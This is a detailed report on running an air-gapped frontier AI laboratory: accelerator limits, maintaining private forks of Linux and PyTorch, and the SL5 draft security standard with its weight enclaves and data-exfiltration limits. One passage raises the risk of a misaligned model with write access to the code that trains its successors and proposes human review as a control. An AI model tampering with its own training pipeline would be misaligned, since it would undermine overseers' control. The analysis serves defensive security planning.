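*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes serving two models based on V4-Flash on a machine with 16 Ascend 910 chips. One model graded the answers of 20 other language models, and the other answered questions about images. Yu used vLLM-Ascend, an add-on that adapts the serving program vLLM to Huawei's chips, and had to make 12 changes to its source code.

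| Problem | What happened | Yu's response |
|---|---|---|
| Untested combinations of features | The image model crashed when split into two stages, which the text version had never needed | Corrected the add-on's source code |
| Silent errors | The add-on merged separate streams of data between the stages and corrupted the output | Kept the streams separate until the last stage |
| Chip faults under load | Routines tried to use memory addresses that were out of range, which stopped the service | Checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it after a failure |
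| Experimental compiler | The faster mode could run out of memory or freeze | Used a slower mode for the image model |
| Low capacity | Output peaked at about four simultaneous streams of requests and fell at six | Limited the number of streams |

Both models eventually worked correctly, and the image model matched or beat its reference scores on two standard tests. Yu concludes that the engineering effort costs more than the hardware, but measures that effort in source-code changes instead of working hours, so its cost is unclear. Part of the cost recurs because engineers must repeat the changes and tests for each new version of the add-on. Yu deliberately chose difficult models and expects later releases to fix several of the faults.

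Training is harder, and the best public measurements come from *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report by a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute. The team trained V4-Pro further on Ascend 910C chips to improve its answers to planning and scheduling problems. The chips did useful work at 11.67 per cent of their theoretical speed with the published open-source settings, and at 34.22 per cent after changes to the software. At those rates, a job that takes 30 days with the improved software would take 88 days with the original.

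Communication between chips took up 52 per cent of the processing time the team recorded, so the team rearranged how the chips shared the model. It also built AuraKernel, an AI agent that rewrites slow routines and measures the result. AuraKernel made 14 routines about twice as fast on average. One ran nearly 12 times as fast, but the attention routines that took up the most time improved by only 9 to 24 per cent. AI agents can evidently handle some of the specialised work that laboratories have relied on chip makers to do.

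Huawei was part of the group behind this work, which used at least 1,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. The result therefore shows what a laboratory can achieve with its vendor's help, and the job was much smaller than training V4-Pro from the beginning. DeepSeek trained that model on 33 trillion tokens, with 49 billion parameters active for each one. A common estimate of the computing required is six operations per active parameter per token:

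6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

An Ascend 910C can perform about 780 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 34.22 per cent of that speed, 1,000 chips would take about 14 months, even if none failed. Ten thousand chips could finish in six weeks, but the team's results don't show whether a cluster that large would run reliably.

### How closely this resembles an air gap

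| Restriction | Chinese laboratories | Air-gapped laboratory in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Can't freely buy the best chips | Yes | No |
| Can't get the maker's repairs | Yes for restricted NVIDIA chips, no for Ascend | No, but technicians need vetting or escorts |
| Can't get help from the maker's engineers | In part | In part, because few engineers are vetted |
| Receives new public software late | No | Yes |
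| Can't freely report faults or share code | No | Yes |

The differences in the first two rows put the Chinese laboratories in a harder position than an air-gapped American one. A laboratory that buys its chips legally doesn't have to look for unofficial repairs, and can negotiate for spare parts and resident engineers, as Los Alamos does. An air-gapped laboratory therefore shouldn't need to replace its vendor as completely as the users of banned H100s have.

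The Chinese cases are good evidence that outside technicians can repair GPUs and that a laboratory's own programmers can replace some of the vendor's libraries. They are weaker evidence that a laboratory can work without any help from the vendor. DeepSeek reportedly had NVIDIA's help with V3, and Huawei took part in the best-documented training work on Ascend. DeepSeek is also one of China's strongest laboratories, and a team with less experience in low-level programming might do much worse.

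All of these laboratories could get public software without waiting and report its faults to others. Yu recommends sending repairs back to the add-on's developers, so that all users share the work of maintaining them. An isolated laboratory could send repairs out only after a security review.

Yu's study appeared 77 days after DeepSeek released V4. On the monthly import schedule described earlier, the model would have taken an average of 29 days to reach an isolated network, as would each later fix to vLLM-Ascend.

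## Google's production kernel: what a private fork costs

A laboratory that fixes PyTorch but can't publish the fix has to reapply it to every later version itself. Google maintained its own changes to Linux this way for years, on a much larger scale. Most machines in its data centres ran Prodkernel, a private fork with about 9,000 patches on top of an older public kernel. Google's engineers have publicly explained why the fork became a burden, and their account is a useful guide to what an isolated laboratory would face.

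### How the fork grew

In 2009, Google had 1,208 kernel patches and about 30 kernel engineers, and moved to a newer version of Linux about every 17 months, according to LWN's report of a talk by Google's Mike Waychison. *Moving Google toward the mainline* (Edge, 2021) reports that by 2021 Google had about 9,000 patches and moved them to a newer version every two years. If both speakers counted patches in the same way, the number grew by about 18 per cent a year.

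Google forked Linux because it needed some features sooner than the public project could accept them. These features included a way to prioritize outgoing network traffic, special rules for stopping jobs when a machine runs out of memory, and a new way for programs to share processors.

Moving the patches to a new kernel version is called rebasing. Engineers apply each patch to the new kernel and resolve conflicts where upstream developers have changed the same code. They then test the whole kernel with Google's own workloads. Andrew Delgadillo, one of the two Google engineers whose 2021 talk Edge reported, gave no staff numbers but called the process "extremely costly", partly because a patch's author might not have looked at it for a year or more.

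A smaller job gives a rough idea of the work. At Google's request, Ubuntu's developers added an Intel network driver to two of their kernels. Launchpad's *Intel IDPF support* records that they had to adapt one of 25 patches for the newer kernel, which was about two months behind the version the driver came from, and seven of 18 for the older one, which was about two years behind. Both results fit a conflict rate of about 2 per cent of patches a month, though the samples are tiny. If seven in 18 of Google's patches also conflicted after two years, engineers would have had 3,500 conflicts to resolve. At a day each, those would take one engineer about 16 years, before any testing.

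Testing after a rebase produced more work, because a fault could come from any upstream change in the previous two years or from any of Google's own patches. Engineers normally find the cause by bisection, testing a version halfway between a good one and a bad one, then repeating with the half that contains the fault. With a fork, they also have to resolve patch conflicts at every step.

Google also got less help from other Linux users. Its heavy workloads exposed deadlocks and other bugs, but its kernel was so old that the reports were of little use upstream. Upstream fixes reached Google only when someone backported them (adapted them to the older code) or when the next rebase brought them in. A reader's comment under Edge's article describes engineers redoing backports for Prodkernel that they had already done for Android and ChromeOS.

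Each delay made the next rebase harder. An engineer who had finished a feature could either adapt it to the current public kernel and propose it upstream, which meant immediate work and possible rejection, or keep it private and move it at the next rebase. Many engineers kept their features private, which added to the patches that had to be moved at the next rebase.

### Icebreaker and the kernel today

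Google responded by creating Icebreaker, a second kernel that follows every major Linux release. Engineers keep each feature in its own branch on top of the public code, test it there, and merge the branches into a complete kernel. For each new Linux release, they merge each branch with it separately. A branch contains only one feature and is based on recent code, so its owner can propose it upstream without first separating it from thousands of other changes.

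The early savings were small. Google dropped about 30 of its 9,000 patches because upstream had accepted them. It also dropped 12 feature branches that had only backported newer Linux features. While the project was catching up, engineers had to resolve conflicts every three or four weeks. Dylan Hatch, Delgadillo's colleague, warned that Icebreaker would turn into another Prodkernel if Google did not get its features upstream.

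By January 2022 the approach looked sustainable. Delgadillo and Hatch (2022), in *An Upstream Friendly Source Control Model And Tooling*, said the number of internal patches was slowly falling. Their slides show Icebreaker on Linux 5.15 just after 5.16 came out. Each upgrade took less time than an upstream release cycle because automated tools merged the branches and ran the tests.

Google has since made some private features public, including ghOSt, a system that lets Google set its own rules for which task runs on which processor. Rhoden and Don (2024), in *Optimizing Google Search and beyond with pluggable scheduling*, reported that custom rules let a Search machine handle 10 per cent more queries in a benchmark, with 27 per cent less delay for the median query. A fork can therefore be valuable to its owner. The ghOSt developers then worked with Meta on sched_ext, a public system for the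 same purpose, which Meta (2026) says has been part of Linux since version 6.12. A company can now load its own scheduling rules into the standard kernel instead of patching it. By 2024 Google was starting to move its rules to sched_ext.

Google's production-kernel group had 12 public repositories in October 2025, including one for live updates, which change the kernel with little interruption to running work. Kernel Newbies' *Linux 6.19 was released on Sunday, 8 February 2026* (2026) describes a new public live-update feature that preserves selected memory and devices during the change. This feature could help speed up updates to Google's whole fleet, which Rhoden and Don said can take months because the company limits how many machines it disrupts at once. The slides and repositories don't give a current patch count or show whether Google has retired Prodkernel.

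### Moving security fixes by hand

Between rebases, a fork's owner has to bring in urgent fixes one at a time. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) studied 6,464 kernel vulnerabilities and found that half of the fixes added four lines or fewer. Most of the work is deciding whether a fix is relevant, adapting it to older code and testing it.

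When a fix conflicts with an old public kernel, the maintainers may leave adapting and testing it to whoever needs it. In August 2025, Greg Kroah-Hartman (2025) told developers that a video fix would not apply to Linux 5.4. He listed the commands to reproduce the conflict and asked anyone who wanted the fix there to adapt it, test it and send it in.

Przymus and colleagues found that the median time between the introduction of a flaw and its repair was 1,112 days in Linux 6.12 and 2,677 days in Linux 5.4. Part of the difference arises because Linux 5.4 dates from 2019, so its flaws have usually existed for longer. Severity ratings did not predict which flaws were fixed sooner, so a laboratory can't assume that developers will backport the most serious fixes first.

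A small team can handle a large number of fixes if it shares the work. The Civil Infrastructure Platform supports Linux for at least ten years in power stations, railways and similar systems. LWN's *Leading items* (2025) reports that its five-person kernel team considers more than 1,000 patches a month, and looks at about 2,000 CVE entries a month for one kernel version alone. Software first rules out flaws in parts of Linux that the team's project doesn't use. The team relies on the public Linux project's backports for as long as they last, and several companies use the result. An isolated laboratory with a private fork would have neither public backports nor other users for its own changes.

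Old patches can also contain bugs that nobody is looking for. Canonical's *stonking sauce review* (2026) examined the patches that Ubuntu adds to Linux. Four came from Clear Linux, which Intel discontinued in 2025, and one of them passed a time in milliseconds to a function that takes a different unit.

### A cost model for a PyTorch fork

Suppose a laboratory has N local patches and moves them to a new PyTorch version every T days. Upstream developers make r commits a day, and each commit has a 1-in-K chance of conflicting with a given patch. Resolving a conflict takes h days, and retesting the fork takes V days of work per move. The yearly cost in days of work is then:

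cost = (365 / T) × [N × (1 − e^(−rT/K)) × h + V]

For r, the example uses 43, the average for PyTorch 2.10 and 2.11. The other values are assumptions:

- The laboratory has 200 patches.
- K is 20,000. This gives about three times the monthly conflict rate in the Ubuntu example, because PyTorch has much less code than Linux and a laboratory would mostly change the parts under active development.
- A conflict takes half a day to resolve after eight weeks, one day after six months and two days after a year, as engineers forget the patch and more code around it changes.
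- Each full retest takes 10 days of work.

| How often the fork moves | Conflicts per move | Conflicts per year | Resolving them (days) | Retesting (days) | Total (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every release (8 weeks) | 23 | 149 | 74 | 65 | About 140 |
| Every six months | 65 | 131 | 131 | 20 | About 150 |
| Every year | 109 | 109 | 218 | 10 | About 230 |

Moving less often reduces the number of conflicts, because a patch that upstream developers have disrupted three times since the last move needs only one repair. The yearly schedule takes more work only because each repair takes longer. If a year-old conflict took one day to fix instead of two, yearly moves would take the least work, at about 120 days. Google's experience with forgotten patches suggests that old conflicts are harder to fix, but nobody has published the measurements needed to confirm this.

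The table leaves out urgent fixes. If these conflict as often as local patches do, a laboratory that moves to a new release once a year would have to adapt about 31 per cent of them by hand, compared with 6 per cent if it moves with every release.

Maintaining 200 patches would occupy roughly one engineer working about 220 days a year. The workload grows if the laboratory keeps adding patches and never sends any upstream. At Google's 18 per cent annual growth, 200 patches would become about 460 in five years, and keeping up with every release would then take about 235 days a year. Google could reduce the number of patches it maintains by publishing some. An isolated laboratory would first need a security review, and it might never be able to release the patches that contain its best ideas.

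### Backends and forks in machine learning

Chip makers can often avoid forking PyTorch by writing an out-of-tree backend, a separate package that adds support for their chip. When a program uses PyTorch to multiply two matrices, PyTorch looks up the routine for the device that holds them in a table. The backend adds its own routines to that table, so its developers don't have to edit PyTorch's source. Huawei's torch_npu works this way. The developers still have to adapt and test the backend when PyTorch's internal interfaces change, and users have to wait for a version that matches their PyTorch release.

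Intel launched Intel Extension for PyTorch as a separate package in 2020 and stopped regular releases after version 2.8, because it had moved most of the package's improvements into PyTorch itself. Anyone who changes PyTorch now has to keep Intel's code working, or at least notices when the public tests fail.

AI laboratories have also written about their forks. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained models with its own fork of Microsoft's DeepSpeed, a library for training on many GPUs. In March 2023 it moved to a current version of DeepSpeed from one about two years old, and kept the old version available for users who still needed it. In April 2025 DeepSeek explained why it would not publish its internal serving software, which had begun as a fork of vLLM more than a year earlier. DeepSeek had since changed the software heavily and tied it to its own cluster tools. It said its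 small research team could not maintain the software for outsiders, so it would contribute individual features to public projects instead.

DeepSeek's choice suggests that separate features are easier to share and maintain than one large modified program. But the company was writing about what it could publish, and did not say that the fork had failed internally.

### Whether a large laboratory could live with a fork

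Large laboratories already write much of their own software, and a frontier laboratory could easily pay one engineer to maintain 200 patches. Google ran its search engine on Prodkernel for years, so a laboratory could cope with even a fork that has thousands of patches. This is good reason to think an isolated laboratory could keep its software working.

Much of a laboratory's own software also takes less work to maintain than the model suggests. DeepSeek's matrix library, DeepGEMM, is a separate program that PyTorch can call. A new PyTorch release can't cause conflicts in its code, although a changed interface may break the connection between them. An isolated laboratory could keep most of its secret methods in separate packages like this and edit PyTorch only where it must.

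*Icebreaker* (Delgadillo and Hatch, 2021) explains that Google often had to backport support for new machines, which took more work as its kernel aged. A laboratory with an old PyTorch fork would face the same work when it bought a new generation of GPUs. It would need engineers who understood both the fork and the hardware, and these would probably be the people its researchers most wanted for other projects.

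### AI agents as maintainers

AI agents may sharply reduce these costs. In 2026 Jarred Sumner, who created the JavaScript runtime Bun, reported using AI agents to port 535,496 lines of it in 11 days. Anthropic, which sells such agents, owns Bun, so the report is not independent. But resolving 23 patch conflicts is a far smaller task, so agents could finish it quickly even if they took ten times as long per line.

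If agents resolved the conflicts and an engineer needed only an hour to review each resolution, following every release would take about 84 days a year in the model, instead of 140. Retesting would account for more than three-quarters of those 84 days, so further savings would have to come from faster tests.

Bun's existing tests gave the agents a clear target because a web request or file operation usually has one correct result, but numerical code often has a range of acceptable results. If an agent moves a patch but keeps the same chip and order of operations, engineers can require its output to match the old version exactly. On a new chip the rounding may differ, so the test has to allow small differences, and a small error could pass. Some faults appear only when thousands of GPUs work together, so testing for them takes time on an expensive cluster.

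Agents also have less to learn from when the hardware is new, because there is little public code for it and some of its behaviour may be undocumented. The Shenzhen team's AuraKernel sped up routines for Huawei's chips, but speed is easy to measure, so it is a better target for an agent than correctness over a long training run.

An isolated laboratory could use its own strong models for this work, but that would give them write access to the software that trains their successors, which would be dangerous if a model were misaligned. The laboratory could let agents resolve routine conflicts and require an engineer to read every change to the code that calculates gradients or saves weights, though this review would use up some of the time the agents saved.

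## The SL5 draft standard: a design for an air-gapped frontier laboratory

An isolated laboratory would have to arrange its import routes, spare parts and supplier visits before it disconnected, and some of that would take years. The SL5 draft of March 2026 is the most detailed public plan for such a laboratory. It covers the building, network and chips in detail, but software updates and repairs only briefly. The experience of Livermore, Meta, Google and others can fill some of those gaps.

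### RAND's five levels

RAND drew up its security levels in 2024 after interviewing 32 experts and listing 38 ways to steal a model's weights. Each level corresponds to the attackers a system should usually be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
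| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

RAND asks for software updates that are "moderately frequent" at SL1, "frequent" at SL2 and "very frequent" at SL3. A laboratory at SL4 has to keep up that pace while isolating its weight storage and limiting how fast data can leave. RAND asks for both because its list of attacks includes exploiting flaws that already have a patch and getting into air-gapped networks.

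According to SecurityWeek, RAND suggested that the measures for SL5, its top level, could take five years to put in place. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3.

### The Task Force and its draft

Thiergart and Philip Reiner started the SL5 Task Force in March 2025 to bring together security staff from AI laboratories, government specialists and data-centre operators. They want laboratories to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. In the draft, Thiergart and colleagues aim for laboratories to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. The Institute for Security and Technology, the non-profit that hosts the project, gives an activation time of three to six months on its web page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

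The adversary in the draft has about 1,000 experts, up to $1 billion, and knowledge years ahead of published research. Thiergart and colleagues expect that a laboratory close to fully automating AI research will get more value from using its best model for research than from selling access to it. If they are right, such a laboratory would give up less by disconnecting the model from customers than it would today.

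The draft is version 0.1, and the Task Force expects to revise it substantially. It adapts 43 controls from NIST's general catalogue, chosen because they take years to prepare. Its references include "SL5 Novel Recommendations", a preliminary document from November 2025, and its staffing rules come from a separate framework from the same month. According to MATS's *Guy*, a profile of one of the draft's contributors, the team is now building mock SL5 data centres with frontier laboratories.

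### Two boundaries

The design has an air-gapped research network with smaller air-gapped networks, called weight enclaves, inside it. Every computer on either network has to be in a Red Zone, a shielded area built to the US intelligence agencies' standard for secure rooms. Training, and any other work that needs direct access to the protected weights, takes place in an enclave. A new PyTorch release would pass through the design as follows:

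1. **Staging.** The release arrives in an area physically separate from the internal systems, where software screens it for hostile content. This screening covers code and configuration files as well as training data.
2. **Research network.** If it passes, researchers can use it. AI models can also write and run experiments there without full human review, in confined environments with few privileges.
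3. **Weight enclave.** Staff test and sign the release before it can run near the weights. The accelerators themselves check signatures, including those on individual GPU routines. Nobody may write code interactively in an enclave.

The draft is inconsistent about the first step. Its overview requires both software and a person to review all outside data before it leaves staging, but the detailed control requires human review only of material the software has quarantined, and allows a laboratory to review just a sample of that. The difference greatly affects how long imports take, because a PyTorch release contains thousands of files.

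Hardware also limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so that an undetected thief would need too long to copy a model:

time to copy the weights = size of the weights / outbound rate

A model with 1 trillion parameters at two bytes each occupies 2 TB. For its theft to take two years, the limit on data leaving the enclave would have to be about 32 kB a second. The draft sets no figure, but 32 kB a second would allow roughly 8,000 tokens of uncompressed text a second, enough for 160 AI agents that each receive 50 tokens a second. A laboratory with thousands of agents would need a higher limit or much shorter outputs. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave.

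The limit would also affect fault reports. Sending out a full dump of one B200's memory, about 180 GB, would take 66 days at 32 kB a second. A supplier's engineer would have to read it inside the enclave, or staff would have to carry it out on an encrypted drive.

### Updates, repairs and suppliers' staff

The draft includes neither the maintenance family of controls from NIST's catalogue nor the control for flaw remediation, which includes installing security updates within a set time. Its published open questions cover staff vetting, hostile data and links between sites, but not patching or vendor support.

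Thiergart and colleagues may have left these subjects for later. They state that most controls from existing high-security systems also apply, and they plan to build the complete standard on the requirements for Impact Level 6. But a rule about patching doesn't ensure that staff follow it. Auditors found a flaw from 1990 still unpatched on a classified missile-defence network.

Several of the 43 controls would nevertheless affect updates and repairs:

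- The laboratory must assess a component before accepting an update to it. The draft's own guidance discusses only tests on samples of new accelerators.
- Suppliers must have a process for correcting flaws. Nothing sets a deadline for bringing the correction inside.
- The laboratory must vet outside developers who work on critical components. It could do this for a chip maker's engineers but not for everyone who contributes to PyTorch.
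- Where the supply-chain risk is unacceptable, the laboratory should develop a critical component itself and keep the source code, build scripts and tests. This is the draft's most useful advice for open-source software.
- Visitors without the highest level of vetting need a continuous escort in a Red Zone, and staff must log what they do.
- Cameras, microphones and video calls are forbidden there, so a technician can't show a broken machine to a specialist elsewhere.

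The accelerators must also reject firmware that their manufacturer hasn't signed, which rules out local repairs to it.

Links between sites also need vendor support. The draft puts two encryption devices from different suppliers in series on each link, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic, but the link stops if either device fails. Thiergart and colleagues list backup arrangements for these devices as an open question. Until they settle it, a laboratory would depend on spares and quick repairs from both suppliers.

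### What the laboratory would need

| Requirement | Case that supports it | What the draft provides |
|---|---|---|
| Full local mirror, including source code | PyTorch 2.15 won't install if one required library is missing | Advice to keep source for critical components |
| Regular imports with a short hold | Users or security companies caught all seven malicious 2026 releases within a day | Staging and screening, with no time limit |
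| Emergency import route | A B200 attention routine gave wrong results | Nothing specific |
| Local builds | LiteLLM's source was clean when its packages were not | Advice to keep build scripts and tests |
| Connected twin cluster | Livermore's suppliers can examine faults on Tuolumne | Nothing specific |
| Spare hardware | Meta's large clusters lose servers every day | Diverse suppliers, but no stock of parts |
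| Vetted supplier engineers | HPE's staff work inside Livermore | Vetting levels and escorts |
| Sanitised fault reports | An intruder took login tokens from Okta's support files | Limits on outbound data, but no procedure for reports |

The twin would be a smaller cluster outside the air gap with the same chips and software. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's proposal for a US government programme, also suggests a national reserve of critical AI components, similar to the country's petroleum reserve. The reserve would help most if many laboratories needed the same parts at once. Laboratories would still need spare parts on site, since parts from the reserve would take time to deliver and inspect.

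### A worked estimate

How many people would this take, and how long would software wait? Suppose the laboratory has 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers. Meta's newer data imply about 22 hardware interruptions a day at this size. Everything else here is an assumption:

- Staff close a batch of imports every 14 days and take 10 days to review, transfer and install it. A seven-day hold runs during the review.
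- Testing and signing software for the enclaves takes seven more days.
- An urgent fix reaches the research network in two days and the enclaves in three.
- Each batch contains 150 changed packages. Reviewing a package takes two hours, and testing the batch takes 10 days of work.
- The laboratory imports 73 urgent fixes a year, each needing two days of work.
- Three engineers build software from source. Maintaining 200 PyTorch patches takes another 140 days of work a year.
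- Four engineers run the connected twin. The laboratory also sends out 250 fault reports a year, which take three days of work each.
- Two technicians spend three hours on each hardware interruption.
- Suppliers keep two engineers on site at all hours.
- A full-time employee works 220 eight-hour days a year.

The earlier import-delay formula gives the average and longest waits:

| Destination | Average delay | Longest delay | Urgent fix |
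|---|---|---|---|
| Research network | 17 days | 24 days | 2 days |
| Weight enclaves | 24 days | 31 days | 3 days |

The most sensitive machines would therefore run the oldest software. The enclaves should contain only the programs they need, so many fixes wouldn't apply to them, which reduces the risk. The software that confines AI agents on the research network needs the emergency route as much as anything in an enclave does, because those agents can run code that nobody has read.

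| Work | Full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Reviewing, testing and importing software | 6.3 |
| Local builds and private patches | 3.6 |
| Twin cluster and fault reports | 7.4 |
| Hardware repairs | 27.4 |
| Suppliers' engineers | 10.0 |
| Total | About 55 |

A connected laboratory would employ many of these people anyway. Half of the repair staff are there because the draft requires two authorised people in a Red Zone at all times. If the laboratory decided that two technicians repairing different servers in the same hall satisfied the rule, it would need about 14 fewer technicians. The estimate is also too high because a restart resolves some interruptions without a technician.

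At $500,000 each, the 55 people would cost $27.5 million a year, less than 1 per cent of the price of the GPUs at $30,000 each. A twin of 1,000 GPUs and 1,000 spares would add $60 million. The import delay would also be tolerable. If an upgrade that made training 5 per cent faster reached the enclaves 24 days late, the laboratory would lose the equivalent of 1.2 days of computing on the whole cluster.

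Vetting is harder to fit into the Task Force's timetable. All 37 technicians and suppliers' engineers would need the highest level of vetting to work unescorted. If vetting takes 12 months, a laboratory that started it after deciding to activate SL5 would miss the six-month target by six months. To meet the target, it would have to start vetting support staff before the decision. If a quarter of them left each year, about nine replacements would be in vetting at any time.

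### Speed, cost and recruitment

Security that slows one laboratory helps its competitors. Nevo acknowledges this and argues that laboratories should prepare the tools for SL5 without necessarily using them yet. He expects that the preparation itself will not slow AI progress. The Institute for Security and Technology makes a similar case for keeping SL5 available as an option. This is a good reason to start preparing, but a laboratory would still be slower once it activated SL5.

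The draft reduces that later burden by letting researchers and AI agents experiment freely outside the enclaves. Thiergart also wants a much simpler set of training software, which would leave fewer packages to import, review and repair. She described this as an open research problem, and PyTorch's dependence on exact versions of NVIDIA's libraries suggests it will be difficult.

A laboratory can remove some of the friction before activation. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO* recommends giving engineers an early version of a secure way to access weights, collecting their complaints and letting them return to the old method while staff improve the new one. A laboratory could test its package mirror the same way, keeping the public internet available for anything the mirror lacks.

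Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would require tens of billions of dollars. He wants the government to own them and run them with private partners, much as it does with the national laboratories. He would begin with small pilot sites that serve finished models but don't train new ones. These sites would test locks, shielding and staff procedures well but provide little evidence about frequent PyTorch imports or faults in large training runs. Thiergart suggests that the government could reward laboratories for reaching SL4 or SL5 with cheaper power or exemptions from building rules.

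Recruitment is the hardest of the three. Thiergart considers US security clearances too slow for the industry and says that many technical staff aren't US citizens. The draft replaces clearances with five levels of private vetting, with repeat checks every 13 to 18 months. Thiergart and colleagues concede that private checks may not be enough against this adversary and that government involvement may be necessary. They haven't settled how to vet foreign citizens to the same standard, or how much employee monitoring California and Illinois would allow.

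The access rule makes the shortage worse. The highest level is meant for people with custody of the weights, but the draft requires everyone else to have an escort in a Red Zone, and every computer on the research network is in one. Read literally, the rule requires ordinary researchers to have either the highest level or a constant escort. Applying it to 1,000 researchers would overwhelm any vetting programme that already struggled to supply 37 support staff. A later version could fix this by requiring a lower level for offices than for the halls that hold the weights.

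The draft allows secure offices in cities such as San Francisco. Thiergart said that frontier engineers would refuse to move to the desert to live beside a data centre. A chip maker could provide vendor support by keeping vetted specialists in one of these offices, where they could read original logs from the research network without travelling to the cluster. Work inside an enclave would still require a visit.

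### Isolating only the weights

A laboratory could instead keep its research network connected to the internet and isolate only the enclaves. RAND gives a good reason to treat weights separately. Most people who use a model don't need to read all its weights, so the laboratory can limit these users to interfaces that make the weights difficult to copy. But many researchers and engineers have to know the model's architecture.

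Researchers on a connected network could install a new PyTorch release the day it came out, report bugs freely and use outside programming assistants. Only software going into an enclave would have to wait. Isolation would affect everyday experiments much less, though the next large training run would still need imported and signed software.

It would help much less with repairs, because if most of the GPUs train protected models, most hardware faults will occur inside an enclave. The laboratory would still need the spare parts, as well as the technicians and suppliers' engineers, who make up about two-thirds of the staff in the estimate.

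The main sacrifice is the secrecy of training methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that these methods are spread across code, documents, experiments and people's memories, so a laboratory can't lock them in one place. Their study for RAND equates a year of progress in algorithms with roughly tripling effective computing. A rival one year behind could therefore gain as much from stolen methods as from tripling its chips. A rival with very few chips would gain less, since it would still have to train its own model.

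The other weakness is sabotage. An attacker on the connected network could alter training code before staff signed it, and the enclave would accept the altered code unless reviewers noticed the change.

Government guidance doesn't treat an air gap as the default either. According to the law-firm summary *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) calls for several layers of protection and "sometimes physical air-gapping".

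Neither design settles how customers would get access to the model. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable attackers. In a January 2026 comment on Hacker News, luiscosio, who works on SL5, described prototypes that pass questions and answers through very narrow channels, including serial cables and sound, but did not claim that these were practical for today's models. A laboratory would have to accept more risk to sell access to its best model, offer customers a weaker model, or keep its best model for its own research.

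A laboratory could isolate its enclaves first and its research network later. The enclaves' mirror, import routes and vetted engineers would already be in place, although the import team would have to handle many more packages.
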